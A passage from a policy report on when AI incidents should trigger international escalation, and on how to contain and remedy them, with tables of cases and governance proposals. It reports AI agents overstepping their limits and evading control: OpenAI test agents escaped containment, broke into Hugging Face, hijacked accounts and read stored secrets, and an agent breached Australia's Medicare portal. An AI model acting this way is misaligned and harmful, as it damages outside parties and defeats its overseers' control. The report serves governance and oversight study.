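They illustrate the layers with Pravda, a network of more than 280 websites with links to Russian military intelligence. It publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, which AI developers may collect as training data. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated Pravda's stories 33% of the time. Developers can block the known sites, but new ones appear. Cleaning the models could mean retraining them across the industry, and no single organisation controls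 all of them. Nobody can know at first how much of the damage is permanent, so assessors start from the worst plausible estimate and revise it later.

An event below all these thresholds can still justify an alert, but only if it came close to causing Level 4 or 5 harm and the same failure is plausible in other developers' systems or in other countries.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and to invented variations on them. Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action.

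| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Escalate | Severe harm to infrastructure in several countries |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot | Escalate | Harm in at least twelve countries |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Cross-border spread and irreversible harm, including deaths |
| Russian influence campaign | Escalate | Severe harm when assessed as one pattern |
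| Pravda's contamination of training data | Escalate | Severe harm when assessed as part of that pattern |
| Exposed database at Moltbook | Alert | Near miss that could recur on other platforms |
| AI agent's public attack on a software volunteer | Alert | Minor harm, but a danger if many agents did the same |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed use of AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
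| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a future school attacker | Discard | AI did not help cause the attack |

The espionage case escalated on severity alone, since it met none of the immediate triggers because Anthropic kept control of Claude throughout. Moltbook led only to an alert because the researchers reported the exposed database and the company secured it within hours. If criminals had used the digital keys to make payments, the same criteria would have led to escalation.

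Two of the three discards are hard to reconcile with the criteria. Gomez and colleagues state that they exclude no field of use, but they discarded the Israeli case because it was military. They estimate that it would otherwise have scored Level 5, the highest severity in the test, so applying their rules strictly would have produced six escalations. They also discarded the ricin case, in which nobody knew whether the suspect had used AI, although their rule for uncertain evidence is to keep an incident under review. They do ask whether they need a "hold for investigation" category. If investigators had found that a chatbot gave expert help with the poison, the weapons trigger would have applied at once.

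The severity ratings also look inconsistent. Gomez and colleagues write in one passage that the combined harm from the Grok images crossed the severity threshold, but in another they rate it at Level 3 and attribute the escalation to cross-border spread. They think the scale works badly for psychological harm because it was built around outcomes that are easier to count, such as injuries and financial losses. It also makes no allowance for child victims.

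The test is useful for finding such faults, but it can't show how often the criteria would give the right answer. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents partly to explore difficult cases, and judged the results themselves, whereas Edelstein and colleagues had 175 events and an independent panel to check against. The AI test relied on published accounts, some of them written long after the event, but a duty officer would have a few uncertain facts and perhaps an hour to decide. Gomez and colleagues recommend exercises with policymakers, developers and the public, but have not yet run one.

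The May 2026 revision keeps the eight criteria and reports the same ten outcomes, including the discarded military case. It acknowledges more fully that a severity scale involves value judgements, because assessors must compare deaths with distress or damage to democracy. Harms that are easy to count are more likely to reach the threshold. The revision also lists four weaknesses in current reporting rules, while the April version lists three and treats continuing harm separately.

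### Four weaknesses in current rules

The first weakness is that most reporting duties depend on confirmed harm, which a developer may never see, so near misses get little attention. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, information about near misses mostly reaches the AI Office attached to other submissions. If a company includes them in its report on a serious incident, the AI Office may receive that information in an update four weeks later, or in a final report up to 60 days after the incident ends. By then another developer may have made the same mistake.

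Current rules also apply to incidents one at a time. California's law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident, and the AI Act has no provision for adding up smaller ones. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online platforms to assess wider risks, but only once a year and platform by platform. If harm from one AI model spreads across five platforms, it could appear in five separate assessments. Grouping related incidents would help, but more than a third of recent incidents have no known developer, so nobody can check whether they involve the same model.

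A third problem is that some thresholds, such as an infringement of fundamental rights, are legal concepts that nobody can test quickly. The EU's rules for financial firms are more practical. A computer failure can count as major if it affects a critical service and, for example, also affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts longer than 24 hours. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to translate AI harms into measurable signs before an incident happens and to test those signs in exercises. An incident just below a numerical threshold may be as dangerous as one just above it, so these thresholds work best as automatic triggers that officials can supplement with their own judgement.

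Finally, the rules treat harm as an event with a beginning and an end, but psychological harm to chatbot users is ongoing. Some users of any global chatbot will be in distress every week, in many countries, so a rule to escalate all cross-border harm would apply all the time. If officials ignored the harm because it was constant, they could miss a sharp rise.

### Escalating when harm rises above its baseline

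Gomez and colleagues suggest treating continuing harm the way banks treat fraud. A bank expects some fraud every day and investigates when losses rise above an agreed level. Developers would measure how common a harm normally is, and a sudden jump or a sustained increase would trigger escalation.

This would require data that nobody yet collects in a consistent form. OpenAI considers roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week to be at risk, about 0.07% of the total. Anthropic has studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe signs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000 and mild signs in between one in 70 and one in 50. The two companies' figures can't be compared, because OpenAI counted users, Anthropic counted conversations, and they looked for different things. Each company's figures also come from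 a single study, whereas a baseline needs continuous measurement.

Anthropic's study shows why a baseline would be useful. It found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody had agreed how large an increase should prompt a warning to other countries, so each developer could decide for itself whether the trend mattered. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado say the immediate next steps include agreeing on acceptable baselines and on how much change should trigger escalation.

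Regulators could set limits only after developers had adopted common categories of harm and then begun monitoring them continuously. The limits should cover both the rate of harm and the number of people affected. If ChatGPT's user base doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07%, about a million people a week would be at risk, yet a limit based on the rate alone would not be breached.

A baseline could make today's level of harm look acceptable, and a developer could hide an increase by changing how it classifies conversations. Regulators could reduce both risks by setting an absolute ceiling as well as a limit on increases, and by having outsiders check the measurements. They would also need figures from hospitals on what happens to users after the conversations.

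### A stolen model under two sets of rules

The theft of model weights described earlier, in which nobody seems to have used the copy yet, shows how the eight criteria work in practice. The assessment would stop at the immediate trigger, but the table continues to the end to show what would happen without that trigger.

| Criterion | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a cause | Unclear, because a person stole the model | Continue |
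| Scope | In scope | Continue |
| Immediate trigger | Yes: the model is powerful and the copy is still missing | **Escalate** |
| Wider pattern | No related theft known | Assess it alone |
| Severity | No known harm to the public | Continue |
| Cross-border spread | The copy may be abroad, but nobody has confirmed any harm | Probably continue |
| Irreversible harm | The developer can't recall the copy, but no harm has followed yet | Open to dispute |
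| Near miss | Severe harm is possible, but nobody has averted it | Alert at most |

The first row shows a flaw in the design. If the thief used ordinary hacking tools, an assessor who reads the question literally could answer that AI did not cause the incident and discard it before reaching the trigger meant for this case. Assessors should therefore check the three immediate triggers first. The cases in the last three rows depend heavily on these triggers, because the other criteria mostly concern harm that has already happened.

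Annex 2 was written for disease, so the comparison with AI incidents requires reading "public health" as "public safety". *Global Public Health Security* explains that answering the annex's questions takes some judgement and that officials get examples to guide them.

| Annex 2 question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Yes, if potential harm counts |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes |
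| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Yes, because the thief can send copies anywhere |
| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | Possibly, if governments restrict the developer's products |

Two positive answers are enough to require notification, so the government would have to report the theft. Both tests therefore call for international handling. Under Annex 2, notification starts an international assessment, and the WHO decides later whether to declare an emergency. The AI criteria call for an international response straight away.

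The results differ if the thief takes a weaker model, one no more capable than models anyone can download. Annex 2 would still require notification, because the theft is unusual and the copy could cross borders. The AI trigger would not apply, because the copy adds little to what criminals can already do. If there were also no harm or serious near miss, the incident would be discarded.

It seems better to leave novelty out of the criteria for international escalation. Gomez and colleagues did so because an unprecedented but harmless event doesn't need international action. Evidence from public health supports this choice. In a test by Edelstein and colleagues, the investigator's early answer matched the experts' later view in only 58% of cases on whether an event was unusual and 50% on whether it was serious, compared with 81% on international spread. Early judgements about where an incident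 will spread may therefore be a sounder basis for escalation than early impressions of how serious or unusual it is.

### Who should decide

The developer is usually the first to know about a theft or a loss of control, and it may be the only party that can answer questions about them. But it has the same reasons to avoid escalating an incident as to avoid reporting one, and it lacks the information to judge several of the other criteria. For example, it can tell whether two incidents involve the same version of its own model, but not whether a rival's chatbot is causing similar harm.

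OpenAI's handling of a user who later attacked a school shows the risk of letting a company decide when to pass on a case. OpenAI closed the user's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because it judged that the case fell short of its threshold for a credible and imminent threat. That judgment may have been reasonable, but the company had set the threshold itself, and the public had no say in it.

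A national authority is more accountable than the developer, and it can combine the developer's information with reports from hospitals, police and intelligence agencies. But it may hesitate to embarrass an important domestic company, and its staff may need clearance from other offices first, as many health focal points do.

Some governments may not know whether they can handle an AI incident alone. The parties to the International Health Regulations report every year on 15 capacities, such as surveillance, but nothing similar exists for AI. Gomez and colleagues recommend that countries assess in advance whether they can handle AI incidents, so that a small state doesn't have to work it out during an emergency.

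An international body could act on unofficial reports when a government stays silent or is itself responsible, as Russia was for the influence campaign. Three of the campaign's four parts left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems, and a French government agency, journalists and outside auditors had to connect the parts.

Unofficial sources on AI incidents are still weak, however. The OECD's incident monitor processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, but takes one to four days to process an event, favours English-language media and doesn't verify the articles' claims. An international body that escalated incidents on news reports alone would raise many false alarms, and a hostile government could plant stories to damage a foreign company.

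The decision is best shared among the developer, the national authority and the international coordinator. For the three immediate triggers, escalation should be automatic, and the developer should have to tell its national authority and the coordinator at the same time. For everything else, the national authority should have a fixed period, perhaps 24 hours, to decide whether to escalate. If it misses the deadline, or if credible unofficial reports contradict its decision, the coordinator should be able to escalate after asking for the authority's view. Any of the three parties should be free to send an alert, since an unnecessary alert does much less harm than an unnecessary mobilisation.

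The WHO's Director-General can declare a health emergency without the affected state's consent, and governments accept this partly because his recommendations don't bind them. Governments may object to an outside body escalating an AI incident against their wishes, so the same limit could apply. Escalation would bring the right people together and give them the facts, but each government would still decide what to do on its own territory.

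## Who can stop an AI incident that crosses borders?

Who can stop an AI incident that crosses borders depends mainly on who has a copy of the model. If only the developer runs the model, the developer can usually stop the incident in every country without help. If a thief has taken the weights, the developer needs help from the police and cloud companies wherever the copy is running. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw every copy, and each affected country has to protect itself.

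### The means of containment

| Who | What they can do | Where it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Suspend accounts, restrict or withdraw a model, stop a training run | Every country, for copies the developer runs | It has to notice the problem and be willing to act |
| Cloud provider | Cut off the computers a model runs on | Its own data centres, in any country | It rarely knows which model a customer is running |
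| Deployer | Disconnect the model from its product or equipment | Its own systems and customers | Other deployers carry on |
| Victim | Shut intruders out and replace stolen passwords and keys | Its own systems | The attacker can move to another target |
| State | Order companies to act, seize computers, block a service on national networks | Its own territory | It needs other governments' help beyond that |

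The developer has the most precise tools and the widest reach. It can suspend one account, switch off one feature or restore an earlier version, so it can often stop the harm without cutting off everyone else. State powers are less precise. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Users elsewhere were unaffected, and some Italians got round the closure with software that disguised their location.

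A cloud provider may own data centres in dozens of countries, so it can act across borders more easily than a government. It usually knows how much hardware a customer rents, but not what the customer does with it. A determined customer can also switch to another provider. When Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, Parler was back online with another host about five weeks later.

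Deployers can act even if the developer disputes that anything is wrong. A hospital can disconnect a chatbot from its booking system and have staff answer the phone instead. A company whose whole service depends on one model may have no alternative, and will hesitate longer.

Governments differ in what they can order. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. According to Latham & Watkins, companies may also face warnings, public disclosure and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the Act. California's SB 53 provides for fines but gives no official the power to switch a model off.

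### When only the developer runs the model

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. The agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | OpenAI staff find unusual activity on an internal server, open a security incident and start to rebuild the server |
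| 8 | The agents reach the internet from the rebuilt server |
| 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face and copy private data and source code |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems, and staff begin stopping the tests |
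| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find that they may be investigating the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

OpenAI missed an early chance to contain the agents. Its staff rebuilt the server within about six hours of opening the incident on 5 July. This closed one of the agents' routes, but they soon tried others. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that the agents had already hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as May.

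The main attack began on Saturday 11 July. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator control of several groups of machines. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing whose agents they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it replaced the stolen credentials, tightened its server controls and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also changed its alarms so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

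These measures protected Hugging Face, but the agents were still running. Only OpenAI could stop them, and it didn't yet know they were its own. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's systems, and at first nobody there connected it with Hugging Face. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first step to stop the tests. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys to OpenAI's security tools, and took full control of a server.

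OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by matching evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the attack on its own systems, but OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the break-in (Fortune, 2026). The technical report supports Fortune's version. It also says that the safeguards on OpenAI's commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so the company was monitoring those products more closely than its own experiments.

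OpenAI needed several attempts to shut down all the models, even though it had full control of them. Staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models and locked away the weights. Six days later they found another version still running.

Governments played almost no part in the containment. Law enforcement had Hugging Face's report by 16 July, but the report named no attacker (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*), but OpenAI had already made its announcement. OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*). OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike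 and the affected companies, but no government, and its list of key events includes no government action.

Other countries mostly asked questions afterwards. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, revealed the AI Office's requests for information in October, almost three months after the breach, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An order to withdraw the main model from sale would have had no effect, because OpenAI had never sold it. Withdrawing the public version of the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, would not have stopped the test version.

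The Hugging Face case was easier to contain than many cross-border incidents would be. Both companies are headquartered in the United States, both wanted the attack to stop, and they reached each other easily.

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal was harder to contain. Stopping the agent didn't fix the flaw it had used. Only the Australian government could do that, and OpenAI didn't report the flaw for twelve weeks. Information Age reports that the company's email then went unread for almost 36 hours. Government staff began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, five days after the email arrived. During those months, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it too.

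The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. Albanese then raised it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and in a speech at the United Nations, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). By then the breach was over, so he could only complain about the delay.

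### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

When a research model gained limited access to the internet in September, OpenAI went further and paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, dates the public announcement to 26 September, almost a week after the pause began. On 28 September, OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

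OpenAI has since made its models easier to stop. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In July, OpenAI took its first step to stop the tests more than eight days after the agents first stole data from a Hugging Face server. A faster switch would have done little to shorten that delay, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it. It could have helped on 19 July if the person who received the alert had been allowed to halt the tests at once and investigate afterwards.

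No outside authority carried out any of these measures. OpenAI decided when to pause, what the pause would cover and when to start again. Its competitors had no duty to pause with it, though several had had similar incidents. A voluntary pause can start quickly, whereas a regulator might have spent the same eleven days establishing whether it had the power to order one. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide that the next incident doesn't justify a pause.

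If a developer refused to stop a dangerous model, only the developer's home government could readily force it to. Other governments could block the service in their own countries, but that would not protect them from an agent attacking their computers from abroad. Even a model that only its developer runs would then be an international problem, because every affected country would depend on that one government's willingness to act.

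### When someone has stolen the weights

Model weights are hard to recover once they leak, as Meta learned in 2023. That February it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta demanded that sites such as GitHub remove copies or tools for downloading them, but people kept sharing the files directly with one another. The leak did limited damage because the model was weak by today's standards, and Meta published its successor openly that July.

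Investigators would first have to find where the copy of a dangerous model was running. The most capable models need a lot of expensive hardware, which narrows the search. RAND recommends that governments share more information about risks with developers and others, including by tracking computing resources. Such tracking would help investigators notice an unexplained cluster of AI chips, but it would not show which model was running there, and many legitimate companies rent similar clusters.

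Suppose that investigators trace the model stolen from the Californian developer to a data centre in Malaysia. If an American cloud company owns the data centre, American officials can contact its head office, and the company can disconnect the customer within hours. If a local company owns it, the officials need help from the Malaysian authorities. Those authorities would have to accept that the evidence was good enough and find a law that let them act, even though nobody in Malaysia had yet been harmed.

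The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with about 80 parties, offers a partial model. Each party must have a contact point that other parties can reach at any hour, and parties can ask one another to preserve computer data before a suspect deletes it. But the treaty's urgent measures are mainly for securing evidence, and local law still determines whether police can shut down a server. China and Russia are not parties, so a thief could avoid such requests by using computers there.

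When governments cooperate, they can disrupt criminal gangs that operate across borders. In February 2024 police from ten countries moved against LockBit, a group that locked victims' files and demanded ransoms. After months of preparation, they took down 34 servers in eight countries. If police had seized the servers one by one, the group could have moved its data. Despite the joint operation, LockBit had a new site running within a week.

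A thief with a stolen model would need only one surviving copy to start again. Seizing servers could still be worthwhile, because it would interrupt an attack in progress and force the thief to find and pay for new hardware. The delay would allow time to protect likely targets. But it wouldn't end the incident, and the governments involved would have to keep looking for surviving copies for years.

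### When anyone can download the weights

Italy's data protection authority repeated its earlier approach in January 2025 against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the company had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, and Microsoft was already offering R1 on its cloud service. The authority was concerned about how DeepSeek handled personal data, so it may not have objected to copies that sent nothing to the company. If the model itself had been dangerous, the order would have done little to reduce the danger.

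After a model's weights are published, platforms such as Hugging Face can still take them down, cloud providers can refuse to run them, deployers can replace the model with a safer one, and governments can ban its use. Each measure makes the model a little harder to obtain, which may deter careless users and amateurs. But a capable criminal will already have a copy, or will find one in a country that has taken no action.

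It is also difficult to tell who is using a published model and for what. RAND points out that people can modify open models with little oversight, which makes an emerging loss of control harder to detect. A developer can see how many customers still use an old version of its hosted chatbot and retire it, but nobody has a complete list of those who have downloaded an open model. Most of them have done nothing wrong, so a worldwide ban would burden thousands of businesses and researchers while doing little to stop a few criminals.

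For these reasons, governments would do better to concentrate on protecting what the model could be used to attack. If it could find flaws in the software that controls water treatment, the operators would need to install fixes, as website owners did after the PHP flaws became public. If it gave expert help with a biological weapon, companies that make DNA to order would need to check suspicious orders more carefully. Such measures work against every copy of the model, including those nobody has found. But they depend on operators and companies in many countries, and an attacker may need only one careless supplier.

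### How much power the state should have

RAND's study of loss-of-control emergencies, published a year before the Hugging Face breach, leaves much of containment to developers. It recommends that they prepare "rapid and flexible" measures, set out in advance how staff should escalate a problem, and hold regular exercises. It recommends that governments agree on common criteria for detecting a loss of control, consider making reports compulsory, and help protect weights from theft. It also calls for more research into containment.

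OpenAI has now promised several of these things. Its technical report describes a new procedure that will define which model behaviours staff must escalate, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart. The rules are sensible, but they are internal, and the company can change them.

A stronger role for government comes from Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. The proposal is for the United States and borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It has three phases:

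1. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument counts as an incident.
2. The developer tells a government agency about an incident immediately, and within 24 hours of discovering it at the latest. The agency coordinates an emergency containment if one is needed.
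3. The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model, and can require all relevant developers to improve their security.

Ortega illustrates the proposal with a hypothetical spear-phishing attack, in which criminals send particular people convincing messages to trick them into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Suppose the developer had claimed that its model couldn't significantly help with such attacks. Evidence that criminals had used the model successfully would weaken that claim, so the developer would have a day to report the evidence, even if it didn't know how much damage the criminals had done. The agency could then bring together the developer, which can close the criminals' accounts, and the organisations that received the messages.

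This definition of an incident avoids a major weakness of current laws, because the duty to report doesn't depend on proof of serious harm. But a developer could word its claims so vaguely that hardly any event would weaken them and require a report, so the agency would need to review each case before the model's release.

The Hugging Face breach would have fallen outside the proposal, which covers only publicly released models. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for models they use internally, and the events of 2026 are a strong reason to require them to. Even then, much would depend on when the 24-hour reporting period began. If it had begun when OpenAI found unusual activity on 5 July, the government would have known five days before the main attack, but if it had begun with the alert on 19 July, the report would have arrived a week after the worst of the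 attack.

An agency that coordinates containment also needs the power to order a halt, because otherwise a developer could attend every meeting and change nothing. The main argument against such a power is the damage it could do if used wrongly. Hospitals, banks and emergency services may rely on the same model, and switching it off could do more harm than the incident. Officials might also use the power to punish a company they disliked.

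A narrow power would reduce both risks. The government could order a developer to stop a particular test, feature or version of a model for up to 72 hours, and would need a court's approval to extend the order. Stopping an internal test would usually do the public no harm, so officials could act on weaker evidence than they would need to withdraw a product that millions of people use.

### How ready governments are

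Few governments seem prepared to use such powers well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information available up to the end of August 2026. Most countries do fairly well on institutions and organisation. But fewer than 30% (at most seven) have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The same is true of the capacity to reduce risks and control how companies deploy AI, which is close to containment. The assessment also finds clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises.

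One caveat to these results is that the study was published by the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, and many of the contributors work for Chinese technology companies. The study also relied on public information, so it may have missed emergency plans that governments keep secret. It would also have given countries credit for plans that exist only on paper, so they could be more or less prepared than the results suggest.

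The Medicare breach suggests that institutions alone aren't enough. Australia had an AI Safety Institute, a national cyber security coordinator and a 24-hour operations centre, but the warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. An exercise would probably have exposed the problem. Many institutes also can't compel developers to act, as The Future Society has pointed out, so during an incident they would have to find a regulator that can and explain the technical evidence to it.

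### What an international coordinator could add

In the Hugging Face case, a coordinator could have helped to identify the source. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and few developers had models capable of such an attack. A coordinator could have asked each of them to search its records for the addresses and accounts that Hugging Face had found. OpenAI might then have recognised its own server up to three days before its monitoring tool raised the alert. The damage at Hugging Face was already done by then, but OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they broke further into its own systems.

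The same kind of request could have helped with the break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models, and with a similar one by a Meta model. According to Ortutay, one testing company, Irregular, ran the tests in these cases. Anthropic was the first to disclose its incidents, on 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Meta followed a week later, and Irregular's spokesperson said Meta's incident involved the problem Anthropic had already disclosed. A coordinator that heard from the first developer could have asked all of Irregular's clients to suspend their tests on the same day and check earlier ones.

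Simultaneous action matters most when a stolen model is running in several countries. A coordinator could set a time for cloud providers and police forces to act together, so that the thief has no warning. To keep the plan secret, it would need to involve only the countries that host the computers and tell the others afterwards. A body that also sends alerts to everyone may find it hard to do both jobs.

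An international body could also pass urgent requests to the country that hosts the computers. The government that wants a server shut down may not know which foreign official can order it or what evidence that official needs. Countries could agree in advance on a standard request that states where the computers are, what evidence shows they are running the model, what the danger is and how long the proposed shutdown would last. Each host country would still decide whether to act, but it could decide within hours if it had already named an official with the power to order a shutdown.

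States without their own specialists would gain the most from a coordinator. A small country that found a dangerous model on a local company's servers might not know how to preserve the evidence, or whether switching the servers off would disrupt a hospital. A coordinator could keep a list of experts from AI security institutes and companies who had agreed to help at short notice, much as the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve does for cyberattacks. It could also check a developer's claim to have contained an incident, which few governments can do alone.

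None of this would force an unwilling government to cooperate. If the computers were in China and the request came from Washington, or the other way round, cooperation would depend on relations between the two governments and on whether their officials had a working channel for such emergencies. Meanwhile, other countries would have to assume the model was still running and protect the systems it was most likely to attack.

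## Who should repair the damage, investigate the cause and spread the lessons?

Withdrawing the pharmacy chatbot stops the incident, but the children who fell ill still need treatment and someone still has to find out why the error happened. People often use one word, "remediation", for three jobs: correcting the model, helping the people it harmed, and finding the cause so that others can avoid the same failure. The table applies the four questions to each job.

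| Question | Correcting the model | Helping those harmed | Finding the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see what is needed? | The developer, and outsiders who test the model | Victims, doctors and local authorities | The developer has the training records, while deployers and victims have other evidence |
| Who has the means? | The developer | Hospitals, online platforms and whoever pays compensation | Specialists with access to the model |
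| Who has authority? | Regulators, each in its own territory | Courts with jurisdiction over the company | Regulators and official investigators, each in its own territory |
| Does it cross borders? | One correction can reach every country | Often, because the company and its money may be abroad | Often, because several countries hold evidence |

The developer is badly placed to decide what victims deserve or to judge its own mistakes, because an honest answer could cost it money.

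### Grok: a quick change and slow legal cases

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner xAI, would undress people in photographs. Anyone could upload a picture of a real person and ask for a sexual version. Grok was soon producing thousands of these images an hour, including some of children, according to *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, an essay on the American law and policy website Just Security. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

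The images were easy to detect because Grok posted many of them publicly. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Authorities in many countries responded within weeks.

| Authority | First steps in January 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on the 10th | Restored access on 1 February, on condition that X kept to promised safeguards |
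| Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Demanded an explanation from X on the 5th | Opened a formal investigation on 12 January |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on the 14th | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January |
| European Commission | Ordered X on the 8th to keep its documents about Grok | Opened a formal investigation on 26 January |

Malaysia also blocked Grok, French investigators searched X's offices in Paris, and Brazilian prosecutors gave X five days to stop the images. Several American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

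X first limited image generation on the platform to paying users. On 14 January it said that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, for any user in any country. It also promised to block the creation of such images where they are illegal, a limit that IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) also mentions. But Reuters reporters who tested Grok later that month still got sexualised images from most of their requests, even when they said the people shown had not consented.

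A Just Security essay attributes the uneven result to a lack of international channels. Governments cared and acted quickly, but each followed its own law and timetable. Indonesia's block and Ofcom's authority applied only within their own countries, so xAI could do the minimum that each country required. The essay argues that this was an easy case, because no country protects sexual images of children, and that governments will do worse when they disagree about the harm. It proposes agreements that would require regulators to notify each other when they find a serious cross-border harm, and governments to provide at least a minimum response.

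The reply is that national action did change the product. X altered Grok nine days after Ofcom first contacted the company and four days after Indonesia's block, and one of the changes applied worldwide. It is hard to tell which pressure worked, since the press, the senators and a dozen governments were all complaining at once. But regulators had already read in the newspapers most of what they would have learned from a notification network.

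The regulators lacked the power to make xAI correct Grok for everyone. Agreements to notify would not have given them that power, but a common demand might have helped. If twenty regulators had asked for the same change on the same day and agreed on a test to check it, X would have gained less by working out what each country's law required. The harm had reached at least twelve countries, which was enough for escalation under the test by Gomez and colleagues.

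The legal cases have moved much more slowly than X's changes to the product. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom called those changes a "welcome development" on 15 January but kept its investigation open. Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and give the company a chance to respond before making a final decision. Replying to a freedom of information request made in January, it confirmed that it had issued no notice of contravention to X or xAI. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it. The Commission's investigation has no legal deadline, and California would have to go to court to enforce its letter.

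These procedures are worth keeping because they protect companies from hasty penalties, but they can't repair the damage quickly. Ofcom also said it could not investigate images that people made in the separate Grok app, because of how the UK's Online Safety Act treats chatbots. Rules for the whole industry may do more in the long run. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

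### Redress when the company is abroad

Correcting Grok did not remove the images that people had already shared. Platforms have to find and delete those, and a victim may not know where the copies are. A British charity runs StopNCII, a service that turns a private image into a digital fingerprint on the victim's own device. Participating platforms can then search for matching copies without receiving the picture. The service works across borders because it depends on companies' cooperation, not on a court's jurisdiction. Since May 2026, American law has also required platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request.

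Compensation is harder to get, even when the victim and the company are in the same country. Ashley St. Clair, an American influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over images that Grok made of her. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring any claim there. A victim in Jakarta would face the same clause and would also have to pay an American lawyer.

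The European Union is about to make some claims easier. Its new product liability law treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. If the developer is outside the EU, a victim can claim against its European importer or representative. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The law would help a European family if the pharmacy chatbot had harmed their child, but it would not help a family in Kenya. It would also be less useful to many of Grok's victims, because it covers psychological harm only when that harm is medically recognised.

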